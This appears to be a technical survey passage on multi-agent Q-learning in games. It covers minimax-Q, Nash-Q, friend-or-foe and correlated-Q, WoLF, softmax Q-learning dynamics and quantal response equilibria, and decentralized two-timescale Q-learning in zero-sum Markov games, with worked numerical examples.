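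The minimax-Q policies had not converged, because converged policies would have broken even with their challengers. The game has 760 states and 25 joint actions, so the table has 19,000 entries, and training visited each only about 50 times on average. The step size also shrank geometrically from 1 to 0.01. Step sizes that shrink this way have a finite sum, so the convergence theorem would not have applied even if training had continued forever.

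### Games in which players take turns

Solving the linear program at each update takes a lot of computation, but it is unnecessary when players take turns. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing, so neither gains from being unpredictable, and each has an optimal deterministic policy.

Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, studied games in which exactly one player acts in each state, though the same player may act several times in a row. Their table needs only one entry for each state and action. Without discounting, the target for an update is

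r + max_b Q(s′, b) if the same player moves next

r − max_b Q(s′, b) if the opponent moves next

The minus sign is there because a good position for the opponent is equally bad for the player who just moved. If a move earns a reward of 1 and leaves the opponent a position worth 4, the move's target is 1 − 4 = −3.

With a discount factor below 1, the usual contraction argument applies. Without discounting, the operator need not shrink distances, so Anderson and colleagues proved convergence differently, for deterministic games that always end within a fixed time. If the table starts at zero, the step size is 1 and the learner keeps trying every action in every state, the table becomes exact after a finite number of updates. The values of final moves are correct after their first update. The values of moves that lead only to positions where every move is final then become correct at their next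 update, and so on back to the start. A step size of 1 works because there is no noise to average out.

No learner can visit every state of a very large game. A single agent's table still correctly predicts what its final policy will earn if the agent has explored every state that policy reaches. But an opponent can steer play into unexplored states, where the table may be badly wrong. Anderson and colleagues therefore train against a chosen list of opposing policies as well as the current greedy policy. Training stops once it finds no new states and the table stops changing. The resulting value is guaranteed against every policy on the list, but not against others.

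They tested this on Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal grid, in a scenario with about a billion states and 16 hand-written policies for each side. Without the list, the red side's learned policy earned less than the value in its table against some of the 16 policies. With the list, both sides earned at least the predicted value against all 16, but the protected policies tended to be more conservative. That training ended after about 500,000 episodes, which would take about 20 minutes at the reported speed of 2.5 milliseconds per episode.

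### Nash-Q and its restrictive condition

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the approach to games with any payoffs. Each agent keeps a joint-action table for every player, so it must observe everyone's actions and rewards. The tables for the next state form a matrix game, known as the stage game. The agent computes a Nash equilibrium of it and updates player i's table towards

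r_i + γ Nash_i(s′)

where Nash_i(s′) is player i's payoff in that equilibrium.

This target does not depend on the opponents' current policies either. But the contraction argument requires that a small change in the table change the value by no more than the same amount, and Nash payoffs can change by much more. Suppose two players each choose C or D. Each gets 10 if both choose C and 1 if both choose D. A player who chooses D against C gets 10.01, and one who chooses C against D gets 0.99. D is always better by 0.01, so the only equilibrium gives each player 1. If both players' payoffs for D fall by 0.02, C is always better by 0.01, and the only equilibrium gives each player 10, which is 9 more than before.

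Games with several equilibria cause a further difficulty, because agents that select different equilibria compute inconsistent targets from identical Q-tables. For example, two friends might want to see a film together but disagree about which one. Seeing either film together is an equilibrium, with rewards of 2 and 1 for one film and 1 and 2 for the other, while going separately gives both friends 0.

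Hu and Wellman's theorem rules out both problems by assumption. It requires one of two properties to hold in every stage game that arises during learning, and the agents must use the corresponding equilibrium in their updates. *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) defines the two types of equilibrium:

- At a global optimum, every player gets the highest payoff available to it anywhere in the game.
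- At a saddle point, no player gains by deviating alone, and no player loses if the others deviate.

In the first case, Nash_i is the largest entry in player i's table, as in single-agent Q-learning. In the second, it is the payoff player i can guarantee against all the others, as in minimax-Q. Both values change by no more than the table does, so the theorem covers cases in which computing Nash_i reduces to one of these two simpler calculations.

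Few other games qualify. The prisoner's dilemma does, because a defector benefits if the other player switches to cooperation, which makes mutual defection a saddle point. The film game does not, because at either outing one friend gets less than the maximum and each friend loses if the other goes elsewhere. Its third equilibrium, in which both randomise, also fails. The condition must also hold for the estimated tables at every stage of learning, including early ones full of errors. If the players have identical or opposite rewards, and their initial tables are likewise identical or opposite, the condition holds throughout. In other games, the agents generally cannot check it in advance because the tables depend on random experience.

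The first version of the proof, from 1998, had a gap. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a counterexample to its central claim that the update is a contraction, and proposed stronger assumptions under which the claim holds. The 2003 theorem does not let the agents alternate between the two types of equilibrium, which matters because the same table can contain both. Suppose two players get 10 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chooses B gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both choosing A is a global optimum and both choosing B is a saddle point, so the update target could be based on either 10 or 1.

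Later work still relies on such assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) adopts the same condition and calls it classical. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) presents convergence results under weaker assumptions overall and argues that Nash-Q's equilibrium computation is unnecessary, but its proof still assumes the equilibrium is a global optimum or a saddle point. For games of fixed length, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) works backwards from the final outcomes to prove that the Q-values converge and the players' potential gains from deviating shrink to zero. This result depends on how the agents select among equilibria, and proving that action probabilities also converge requires the additional assumption that the selection rule is continuous.

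### The grid games

Hu and Wellman also tested Nash-Q on two games to which their theorem did not apply. In both, two agents started in the bottom corners of a three-by-three grid. In the first game, each had to reach the opposite top corner without colliding with the other. In the second, both headed for the middle of the top row, and a barrier above each starting square let an agent through only half the time. An agent could avoid the barriers by going through the bottom middle square, but only one agent could enter it.

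Stage games in both environments violated the theorem's condition, but learning still converged consistently in the first game, which has a unique equilibrium Q-function. It sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) gives the earlier success rate in the second game as 79 per cent. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The results suggest that multiple equilibria are a more serious obstacle in practice than violations of the condition, although two games are too few to establish this.

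Agents using Nash-Q were more likely to find a jointly optimal pair of paths than agents using single-agent Q-learning. Both agents also did better when only one used Nash-Q than when neither did. Delayed Nash Q-learning, a variant in the 2020 paper, collects a batch of samples before it changes an entry. With batches of 50 and a discount factor of 0.8, it reached an equilibrium every time in both games.

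### Friend-or-foe Q and correlated-Q

Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning, from 2001, avoids the equilibrium computation. The designer tells each agent whether the others are friends or foes. With friends, the agent updates towards the largest entry in its own joint table, assuming they will help it get there. With foes, it uses the minimax value. An agent needs to see everyone's actions but only its own rewards. Both rules are contractions, so the values converge in any game, under the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes. The learned values are equilibrium values if the game has a global optimum in every state and the agents treat each other as friends, or if it has a saddle point in every state and they treat each other as foes. In the film game, agents that treat each other as friends would each settle on a value of 2 and go alone to their favourite film.

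Agents whose values converge do not always coordinate, even when a global optimum exists. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (2014) tested a one-state game with three actions per player. If both choose the third action, each gets 1, the highest payoff in the game. The other two actions form a version of matching pennies in which the winner also gets 1. The friend version oscillated or settled on a non-equilibrium in 40 of 100 runs, probably because several entries tie at 1, so the players can pursue different joint outcomes. Nash-Q failed in 95 runs, although the true payoffs have a global optimum. The game also has an equilibrium that mixes the first two actions and gives each player one half, and Nash-Q's theorem does not guarantee convergence if the agents use that equilibrium in some of their updates.

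Correlated-Q, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall introduced in 2003, replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint actions. If a trusted device draws a joint action from this distribution and tells each player their part, no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. In the film game, the friends could toss a coin to choose the film and get 1.5 each on average. An agent can find a correlated equilibrium by linear programming, which is much easier than finding a Nash equilibrium in general, but the agent again needs everyone's actions and rewards.

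A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the agents need a common rule for selecting one, such as maximising the sum of their payoffs or the payoff of the worst-off player. In two-player zero-sum games, every correlated equilibrium gives the minimax value, so correlated-Q has the same convergence guarantee as minimax-Q. In general-sum games, Greenwald and Hall's evidence for convergence was experimental. The contraction argument also fails for correlated-Q in these games. In the game with C and D, the equilibrium payoff jumps from 1 to 10 even though each table has only one correlated equilibrium.

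### Learning fast when losing

All the methods above for simultaneous-move games require an agent to see its opponent's actions. In 2002 Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso tried to achieve convergence by changing only how fast an agent learns. Under their "win or learn fast" rule (WoLF), an agent adjusts its strategy slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. An agent is winning when it earns more than its equilibrium strategy would earn against the opponent's current strategy.

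Matching pennies shows how this works. Let x be player 1's probability of Heads minus one half, and y the same for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is 4xy. If each player moves its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff, at learning rates l₁ and l₂, then

dx/dt = 4 l₁ y and dy/dt = −4 l₂ x

While the rates stay constant, so does l₂x² + l₁y², and the strategies circle the equilibrium without approaching it. WoLF changes the rates according to who is winning. The equilibrium strategy always earns 0, so player 1 is winning when xy is positive and player 2 is winning when xy is negative. During each quarter of the cycle, the winner moves at the slow rate and the loser at the fast one. Because l₂x² + l₁y² is constant within each quarter, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of √(slow rate / fast rate) per quarter.

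If the fast rate is four times the slow one, the distance from 50 per cent halves from one turning point to the next. Suppose player 1 starts at 50 per cent Heads and player 2 at 90 per cent. By the time player 2 falls to 50 per cent, player 1 has reached 70 per cent. The next turning points are 40 per cent for player 2, 45 per cent for player 1 and 52.5 per cent for player 2. The players' current strategies therefore converge, as well as their average strategies.

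Bowling and Veloso proved that play converges to a Nash equilibrium in all two-player, two-action matrix games, including general-sum ones, when both players follow the WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast") rule. The proof assumes that steps are infinitely small and that each player knows its equilibrium payoff and the exact direction of improvement, which depends on the opponent's current strategy.

The practical version needs only the state and the agent's own actions and rewards. Each agent runs ordinary Q-learning and gradually shifts its mixed strategy towards the action with the largest Q-value. It judges whether it is winning by using its Q-values to compare its current strategy with the average of its past strategies. This version often converged in experiments on matrix and Markov games, but the proof does not cover it. Guarantees for payoff-based learning in zero-sum Markov games came later.

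### What each method observes and guarantees

All the guarantees for methods that learn Q-values assume continued exploration and, except in the deterministic turn-based case, suitably shrinking step sizes.

| Method | What an agent must observe | What it computes at each update | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | State, both players' actions, own reward | Minimax value of a matrix game | Correct values in every discounted two-player zero-sum Markov game |
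| Q-learning for turn-based zero-sum games | State, whose turn it is, actions and rewards | A maximum, with its sign reversed when the turn passes | Correct values with discounting; without it, exact values after finitely many updates in deterministic games of bounded length |
| Nash-Q | State, everyone's actions and rewards | Nash equilibrium of the stage game | Equilibrium values if every stage game has a global optimum, or every one has a saddle point, and the agents use it |
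| Friend-or-foe Q | State, everyone's actions, own reward, whether others are friends or foes | Largest joint entry or minimax value | Values always converge; they are equilibrium values if the game has the matching global optimum or saddle point |
| Correlated-Q | State, everyone's actions and rewards | Correlated equilibrium under a common selection rule | Minimax values in two-player zero-sum games; none for general-sum games |
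| WoLF, idealised | Opponent's current strategy, own equilibrium payoff | Direction of improvement and whether it is winning | Strategies reach a Nash equilibrium in two-player, two-action matrix games |
| WoLF, practical | State, own actions and rewards | Ordinary Q-update and comparison with own average strategy | None |

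## What do independent Q-learners do in repeated zero-sum games?

Minimax-Q and similar algorithms need a table of joint actions, so an agent that sees only its own payoffs cannot use them. When two independent Q-learners repeatedly play the same zero-sum matrix game, the outcome depends mainly on how they explore. Greedy learners in matching pennies cycle forever. Softmax learners at a positive temperature settle at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) if they compensate for trying some actions less often. A lower temperature brings the QRE closer to the Nash equilibrium, but the learners then circle it more times before settling. Without any exploration, their play can become chaotic.

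### From the update rule to an equation for strategies

With a single state, the discounted term γ max_b Q(b) adds the same amount to the target for every action. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between values, so many analyses leave the term out. The update for action i is then

Q_i ← Q_i + α [ r_i − Q_i ]

Suppose for now that the agent updates every action in every round, and that r_i is the average payoff of action i against the opponent's current strategy. If α is small, the values change slowly, and a differential equation describes their path well:

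dQ_i/dt = α (r_i − Q_i)

The agent plays action i with probability x_i, which is proportional to exp(Q_i/T). Differentiating this rule gives

dx_i/dt = (x_i / T) [ dQ_i/dt − Σ_j x_j dQ_j/dt ]

An action therefore becomes more likely when its value is rising faster than the average value. Substituting the equation for dQ_i/dt leaves an expression that contains payoffs and Q-values. The softmax rule implies that Q_i equals T ln x_i plus a constant that is the same for every action. The constant cancels, so the Q-values disappear. Measuring time in units of T/α rounds removes the remaining factor α/T, and the result is

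dx_i/dt = x_i [ (r_i − r̄) − T ( ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j ) ]

where r̄ = Σ_j x_j r_j is the agent's average payoff. The literature calls this equation the Q-learning dynamics.

The difference r_i − r̄ is the replicator term, which comes from evolutionary game theory. It makes actions that earn more than average more common, just as organisms that reproduce faster become more common. The part multiplied by T is the entropy term, which pushes the agent towards playing all its actions equally often. For example, if two actions pay the same and the agent plays them 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the replicator term is zero. At T = 1, the entropy term then raises the probability of the rarer action at a rate of about 0.2 per unit of time.

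The entropy term arises because a Q-value, in continuous time, is a weighted average of past payoffs that gives less weight to older ones. With α = 0.01, a payoff from 100 rounds ago has about 37 per cent of the weight of the latest one. An action's past advantage therefore fades unless new payoffs renew it.

Play stops changing when the bracket is zero for every action. This happens when r_i − T ln x_i is the same for all actions, which makes x_i proportional to exp(r_i/T). That is the definition of a QRE, so the resting points where every action has positive probability are exactly the QRE of the game.

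### Closing the gap with the real algorithm

A Q-learner updates only the value of the action it has just played. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, trace the equation to work by Karl Tuyls and colleagues in 2003, whose derivation implicitly assumed that the agent updates all its values at every step. In the real algorithm, the agent plays action i with probability x_i, so on average Q_i changes at the rate α x_i (r_i − Q_i). The value of an action played 1 per cent of the time therefore adapts 50 times more slowly than that of an action played half the time.

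This extra factor prevents the Q-values from cancelling. An agent with values of 1 and 0 has the same strategy as one with values of 10 and 9, but the two strategies can then move in different directions. The resting points are still QRE, but the agents may take a different path to them or never reach them. Goll and colleagues built a model that includes the factor and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, which is not zero-sum. The agents sometimes cooperated for long periods that looked stable but were not. Raising the discount factor made their play oscillate permanently, which the standard equation cannot reproduce because it has no discount factor.

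Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, closed the gap by changing the algorithm. Their agents divide the step size by the probability of the action they have just played:

Q_i ← Q_i + (α / x_i) [ r − Q_i ]

If the agent plays an action 10 per cent of the time, it updates that action's value one tenth as often, but each correction is ten times as large. The average change in the value is x_i × (α/x_i) × (r_i − Q_i) = α (r_i − Q_i), as assumed in the equation. The agent needs no extra information, since it already has its own action probabilities.

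Leslie and Collins proved that when both players of a zero-sum matrix game use this rule with softmax choice, their strategies converge to a QRE with probability 1. The same holds when the players have identical payoffs. This is last-iterate convergence of the algorithm with its random payoffs, not just of an equation that approximates it. The paper also shows that agents who choose actions according to their values cannot generally play a Nash equilibrium, which fits the earlier observation that correct values do not determine how to mix actions. The convergence theorem, as Ozdaglar and colleagues state it, requires a shrinking step size and assumes that the estimated values remain bounded.

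Donmez and Sayin (2024), in *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations*, remove the need to assume bounded values by capping α/x_i at 1. Each update then moves a value no further than the latest payoff, so the value can never leave the range of possible payoffs. This keeps every softmax probability above some positive minimum, so as α shrinks, α/x_i eventually falls below 1 for every action and the cap no longer has any effect. They also extend the convergence result from two players to zero-sum networks of many agents. In their simulations, agents that could observe some of their opponents' actions converged faster.

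Frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls introduced in 2010, uses the same idea with a constant step size. It multiplies α by β/x_i or by 1, whichever is smaller, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. All actions with probability above β then adapt at the same average rate, αβ, while rarer actions adapt more slowly. Because the step size does not shrink, the strategies keep fluctuating around the path the equation predicts.

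Agents can also approximate the equation by changing their strategies less often. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) assumes that an agent samples all its actions and averages their payoffs before each update. According to Goll and colleagues, a discrete-time version of the equation matches simulations well when agents hold their strategies fixed for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not for smaller batches.

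### Why play converges when everyone explores

Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, analysed the Q-learning dynamics in network games, where each agent plays a two-player matrix game against each of its neighbours. An agent uses the same strategy in all its games and adds up the payoffs. The network is zero-sum if all agents' payoffs always add up to zero, and weighted zero-sum if they do so after multiplying each agent's payoff by its own fixed positive number. An ordinary two-player zero-sum game is the simplest case.

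They prove that if every agent has a positive temperature, a weighted zero-sum network game has exactly one QRE. Play converges to it exponentially fast from any starting point at which every action has positive probability. The result holds for any number of agents, even if their temperatures differ and the game has many Nash equilibria.

The proof measures the distance between the QRE strategy p and the current strategy x by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

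D(p ‖ x) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / x_i)

The divergence is zero when the two strategies are equal and positive otherwise. If p is 50–50, D is about 0.02 when x is 60–40 and about 0.51 when x is 90–10. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when p and x are swapped.

Differentiating D for agent k and inserting the Q-learning dynamics gives

dD(p_k ‖ x_k)/dt = (x_k − p_k) · [ r_k(x) − T_k ln x_k ]

Here r_k(x) is the list of average payoffs for agent k's actions when the others play their parts of x. The dot means that one multiplies corresponding entries and adds the products. At the QRE, r_k(p) − T_k ln p_k has the same value for every action. The entries of x_k − p_k add up to zero, so their product with that constant list is also zero. Subtracting it therefore changes nothing, and the equation becomes

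dD(p_k ‖ x_k)/dt = (x_k − p_k) · [ r_k(x) − r_k(p) ] − T_k [ D(p_k ‖ x_k) + D(x_k ‖ p_k) ]

The part with the payoffs can be positive for a single agent, so one agent may move away from its equilibrium strategy for a while. But in a two-player zero-sum game with payoff matrix A, this part is (x₁ − p₁) · A(x₂ − p₂) for player 1 and exactly the negative of that for player 2. Adding the two players' equations cancels it. Leonardos and colleagues show that the weighted sum also cancels in a network. What remains, with all weights equal to 1, is

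dD/dt = − Σ_k T_k [ D(p_k ‖ x_k) + D(x_k ‖ p_k) ]

where D is now the sum of the agents' divergences. The right-hand side is negative unless every agent is at the QRE, so D keeps falling until play gets there. A quantity that always decreases in this way is a Lyapunov function. Leaving out D(x_k ‖ p_k), which is never negative, shows that D falls to at most D(0) exp(−T_min t) by time t, where T_min is the lowest temperature. The argument also rules out a second QRE. Play that started there would stay there, but D would have to fall. In networks that are not zero-sum, the payoff parts need not cancel, and the proof fails.

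The rate is proportional to temperature only when time is measured in the equation's units, each of which lasts T/α rounds. If all agents share the same α and T, the bound after n rounds is D(0) exp(−αn), which doesn't depend on temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't slow the agents' approach to equilibrium per round, as long as the equation remains accurate. It makes them circle the equilibrium faster, so they complete more turns before settling. If T/α differs between agents, no single unit of time works for all of them, but the same proof holds if each agent's divergence is weighted by its own T/α.

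### Cycles and chaos without exploration

When all temperatures are zero, the right-hand side of the formula is zero, so D never changes. Here p is a Nash equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, such as half Heads and half Tails in matching pennies. In that game, each player's strategy is a single probability of Heads, so play moves within a square whose axes are the two probabilities. The points with the same D form a closed loop around the centre, and play follows that loop forever. If player 1 starts at 90 per cent Heads and player 2 at 50 per cent, player 2 is at 90 or 10 per cent whenever player 1 passes through 50 per cent.

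Average play still matches the equilibrium. With no entropy term, player 1's log-odds of Heads change at a rate equal to the payoff advantage of Heads over Tails. The odds return to their starting value after a full loop, so the average advantage over the loop is zero. Player 2 must therefore have played Heads half the time on average. The same reasoning applies to player 1.

The equation at T = 0 describes the limit in which α and T shrink together while their ratio stays fixed, not a greedy Q-learner. In this limit, past payoffs keep their full weight, and agents respond smoothly to the total payoff each action has earned. They cycle in matching pennies because their gradual adjustments overshoot the equilibrium, whereas greedy learners cycle because they switch actions abruptly.

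With three actions, the motion can be far more complicated. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer studied rock-paper-scissors in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), using learning equations equivalent to the Q-learning dynamics at zero temperature. Each player has two free probabilities, so the state of play has four dimensions. Keeping D constant removes only one dimension, so play can still move in the other three.

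If ties are worth 0, play is still regular, although it need not repeat exactly. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer gave one player a bonus for every tie and subtracted the same amount from the other's payoff. The game was still zero-sum, and its equilibrium was still to play each action one third of the time. But from some starting points play became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between initial strategies grew exponentially. Other starting points in the same game still led to regular motion. A game can therefore have a simple, unique equilibrium and still produce learning paths that nobody can predict far ahead. The theorem of Leonardos and colleagues implies that this chaos disappears in the long run if both players have any positive temperature, because D must then fall to zero.

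### The cost of a high or low temperature

A small example shows how much temperature matters. Player 1 receives 2 if both players show Heads, 1 if both show Tails and −1 if they differ, and player 2 receives the negative of player 1's payoff. Let p be player 1's probability of Heads and q player 2's. Heads earns player 1 an average of 5q − 2 more than Tails, and it earns player 2 an average of 2 − 5p more. Both differences are zero only at the Nash equilibrium, where p and q are both 0.4 and player 1 earns an average of 0.2 per round.

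At the QRE, each player's probability is a softmax response to these differences:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5q − 2)/T)) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 5p)/T))

A softmax player plays Heads 40 per cent of the time only if Heads is worth about 0.405T less than Tails. At the Nash equilibrium, the two actions are worth the same, so both players would drift towards playing each action half the time. The Nash equilibrium therefore cannot be a QRE. At T = 1, player 1 ends up playing Heads nearly half the time. Heads is then worth about 0.44 less than Tails to player 2, who settles on playing Heads about 39 per cent of the time.

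The table compares two positive temperatures with the limit of no exploration. The gain from deviating is the most either player could add to its average payoff by switching strategy while the other keeps its strategy fixed. The next column gives the fraction of the distance to the equilibrium that remains after play circles it once, starting nearby. The last column gives the largest constant step size at which the average updates converge when play starts near the equilibrium.

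| Temperature | Player 1 shows Heads | Player 2 shows Heads | Largest gain from deviating | Distance left after one turn | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.173 | 0.6% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.017 | 59% | 0.014 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 100% | none |

At T = 1, player 2 could gain 0.173 per round by always showing Tails, which is large in a game worth only 0.2 to player 1. At T = 0.1, the largest gain is about a tenth of that. *Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) proves that no agent at a QRE can gain more by changing strategy than the highest temperature times the natural logarithm of the largest number of actions. With two actions, this limit is 0.69 at T = 1 and 0.069 at T = 0.1, so the gains in this example are well below it.

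However, learning is less stable at the lower temperature. Close to the QRE, play spirals inwards and takes about 5.2 units of time per turn at either temperature. With α = 0.01, this is about 515 rounds at T = 1 but only 52 at T = 0.1. The distance to the QRE shrinks by about 1 per cent per round in both cases, so after one turn the players at T = 1 have almost reached it, while those at T = 0.1 still have more than half the distance to go.

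Faster circling also makes large steps more likely to destabilise play. Each update moves play in a straight line, while the path it should follow is curved, so play drifts slightly outwards. If the step is too large, this drift exceeds the inward pull of the entropy term, and play spirals away from the QRE even though solutions of the differential equation converge to it. In this example, the largest stable step size is roughly proportional to T² when the temperature T is small. Cutting T from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the possible gain from deviating about ten times smaller but requires steps about a hundred times smaller. The shrinking step sizes in Leslie and Collins's theorem eventually become small enough at any positive temperature, but this may take a long time.

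Rare actions cause another difficulty at low temperatures. If one action is worth 1 less than another and T = 0.1, a softmax player chooses the worse action about once for every 22,000 times it chooses the better one. The adjusted rule divides by that probability, so a single unusual payoff can cause a huge correction. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, had to control this growth in noise to bound how many rounds such learners need.

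To combine stability with closeness to Nash, Leonardos and colleagues propose starting with high temperatures and lowering them slowly enough that play stays near the QRE as the QRE moves. They tested two schedules on an asymmetric version of matching pennies in which one player's gains are always half the other's losses. One schedule started with high exploration and reduced it to zero. The other started low, rose to a peak halfway through and then fell to zero. Play ended at the game's only Nash equilibrium under both. The method is more useful in larger networks, where different Nash equilibria can give the same agent different payoffs. Because the QRE is unique at each set of positive temperatures, gradual cooling leads to one approximate equilibrium regardless of where play starts.

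### When only some agents explore

The theorem requires every agent to explore, and Leonardos and colleagues examined what happens when some do not. In their asymmetric matching pennies, play cycled when neither player explored but converged when just one did. This follows from the formula for dD/dt. If only player 2 has a positive temperature, D falls whenever player 2 is away from its resting strategy. Player 2 cannot stay at that strategy while player 1 is still moving, because player 1's changes alter the payoffs player 2 responds to, so D keeps falling until both players are at rest.

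When only one player explores, that player can settle at its Nash probability while the other settles away from its own. Suppose only player 2 explores, at temperature T, in the game with prizes of 2 and 1. Player 1 can settle on a mixed strategy only if its two actions have the same expected payoff, which requires player 2 to show Heads with its Nash probability of 0.4. Player 2 does so only if its expected payoff from Heads is 0.405T lower than from Tails, which requires player 1 to show Heads with probability 0.4 + 0.081T. At T = 1, player 1 therefore settles at about 0.481, rather than at its Nash probability of 0.4. Above a temperature of about 7.4, the formula gives a probability greater than 1, and player 1 always shows Heads. Leonardos and colleagues also found that, in their game, the other player could end up using a single action when the exploring player's temperature was high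 enough.

Partial exploration was not enough in a larger network. Seven agents formed a line, and each chose Heads or Tails. An agent won 1 for matching the next agent and 1 for differing from the previous agent, and lost 1 for each of these it failed to do. A dummy player at one end always showed Heads, and one at the other always showed Tails. This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, in which the odd-numbered agents always show Tails and the even-numbered agents can mix Heads and Tails in any proportion.

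Leonardos and colleagues ran the dynamics 100 times with each of three patterns of exploration. Without exploration, play did not cycle, because the game has no equilibrium in which every agent uses both actions and the argument for a constant D does not apply. The odd-numbered agents settled on a single action, while the even-numbered ones stopped at different mixtures in different runs. When agents 1, 2 and 3 explored, they reached the same strategies every time, but agents 4 and 6 still had no unique outcome. Every run ended at the same QRE only when all seven agents explored.

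## Can independent Q-learners reach equilibrium in zero-sum games with states, and how much play does it take?

Independent softmax learners can settle in a repeated zero-sum matrix game because the payoff matrix stays the same. In a Markov game, the payoffs at each state include the value of the states that follow, which changes as the players learn. Independent learners can still find the equilibrium values if they update their estimates of future value much more slowly than their Q-values. The known guarantees for methods of this kind require about 1/ε⁸ rounds, ignoring constants, to ensure that neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Methods that adjust strategies directly need about 1/ε⁴ rounds, which is close to the best possible for players who cannot see each other's actions.

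### A matrix game whose payoffs keep changing

At each state s, the players in effect play a matrix game, the stage game, whose payoffs for player 1 are joint Q-values:

Q(s, a₁, a₂) = R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) v(s′)

Here v(s′) is the total discounted reward player 1 can expect from state s′ onwards, given how both players behave.

The equilibrium in one state can change as players learn, even if the rewards in that state stay the same. Suppose the players face matching pennies in state A, with a discount factor of 0.5. If both show Heads, play moves to state B, and any other outcome leads to a state worth 0. At first player 2 defends badly in B, so B is worth 4 to player 1. Heads against Heads in A is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 to player 1, and in equilibrium both players show Heads one third of the time. Once player 2 learns to defend and the value of B falls to 0, A becomes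 ordinary matching pennies, and in equilibrium both players show Heads half the time.

If play can return from B to A, the value of B also depends on the strategies in A, so neither stage game is fixed while the players are learning. The convergence theorem of Leslie and Collins assumes a fixed payoff matrix, so it does not cover this case.

### Decentralized Q-learning, line by line

Sayin and colleagues extended Leslie and Collins's algorithm to Markov games under the name decentralized Q-learning. For every state, each player keeps a local Q-value q(s, a) for each of its own actions, a separate estimate v(s) of the state's value, and a count of its visits. A round has four steps:

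1. The player observes the new state s′ and completes the update for the previous round, in which it took action a in state s and received r: q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + min{1, α/π(a | s)} [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ]
2. It adds 1 to its count of visits to s′.
3. It draws an action from the softmax probabilities π for its Q-values at s′. The temperature depends on the visit count.
4. It receives its reward and updates the value of s′: v(s′) ← v(s′) + β [ Σ π(b | s′) q(s′, b) − v(s′) ]

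Both step sizes shrink as visits accumulate, but β shrinks faster. The first step size is divided by the action's probability, as in Leslie and Collins, and capped at 1.

For example, suppose a player's Q-values in state s are 2 for Heads and 3.1 for Tails. At temperature 1, it shows Heads about a quarter of the time. This time it shows Heads, receives 1 and moves to a state with an estimated value of 2. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. With α = 0.1, the step is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, so the Q-value for Heads rises from 2 to 2.32. In the same round, v(s) moves towards the average Q-value under the player's strategy, about 2.83. With β = 0.01, it moves only 1 per cent of the way.

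This algorithm uses v(s′) where ordinary Q-learning would use the largest Q-value at s′. Since v averages over the player's current strategy, including exploration, decentralized Q-learning is an on-policy method like Sarsa, despite its name. Beyond what any independent learner sees, the player needs to know only a bound on the size of the rewards. It does not need to know that the game is zero-sum.

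### Why the state values must move slowly

A local Q-value q can change because the opponent plays differently in that state or because the estimated value v of later states has changed. A player that sees only its own payoffs cannot tell these causes apart. Two-timescale learning updates v so slowly relative to q that v stays almost constant while q adjusts. The players then face a nearly fixed matrix game in each state, and changes in q reflect the opponent's strategy there.

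To the slow state values, the Q-values look as if they have already settled. Each v(s) therefore moves towards approximately the minimax value of the current stage game. Shapley used the exact version of this update in 1953 to solve zero-sum Markov games, and showed that it is a contraction by the factor γ. In *Supplementary Materials for “Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games”*, Sayin and colleagues write the slow update as

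v(s) ← v(s) + β [ minimax value of the stage game − v(s) + tracking error ]

The tracking error is the difference between what the players currently expect to earn and the minimax value. If it eventually stays below e, the error in the state values eventually stays below e/(1 − γ), which is 2.5e at a discount factor of 0.6. Similarly, the single-agent proof still holds with an extra term that shrinks to zero. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the tracking error becomes small.

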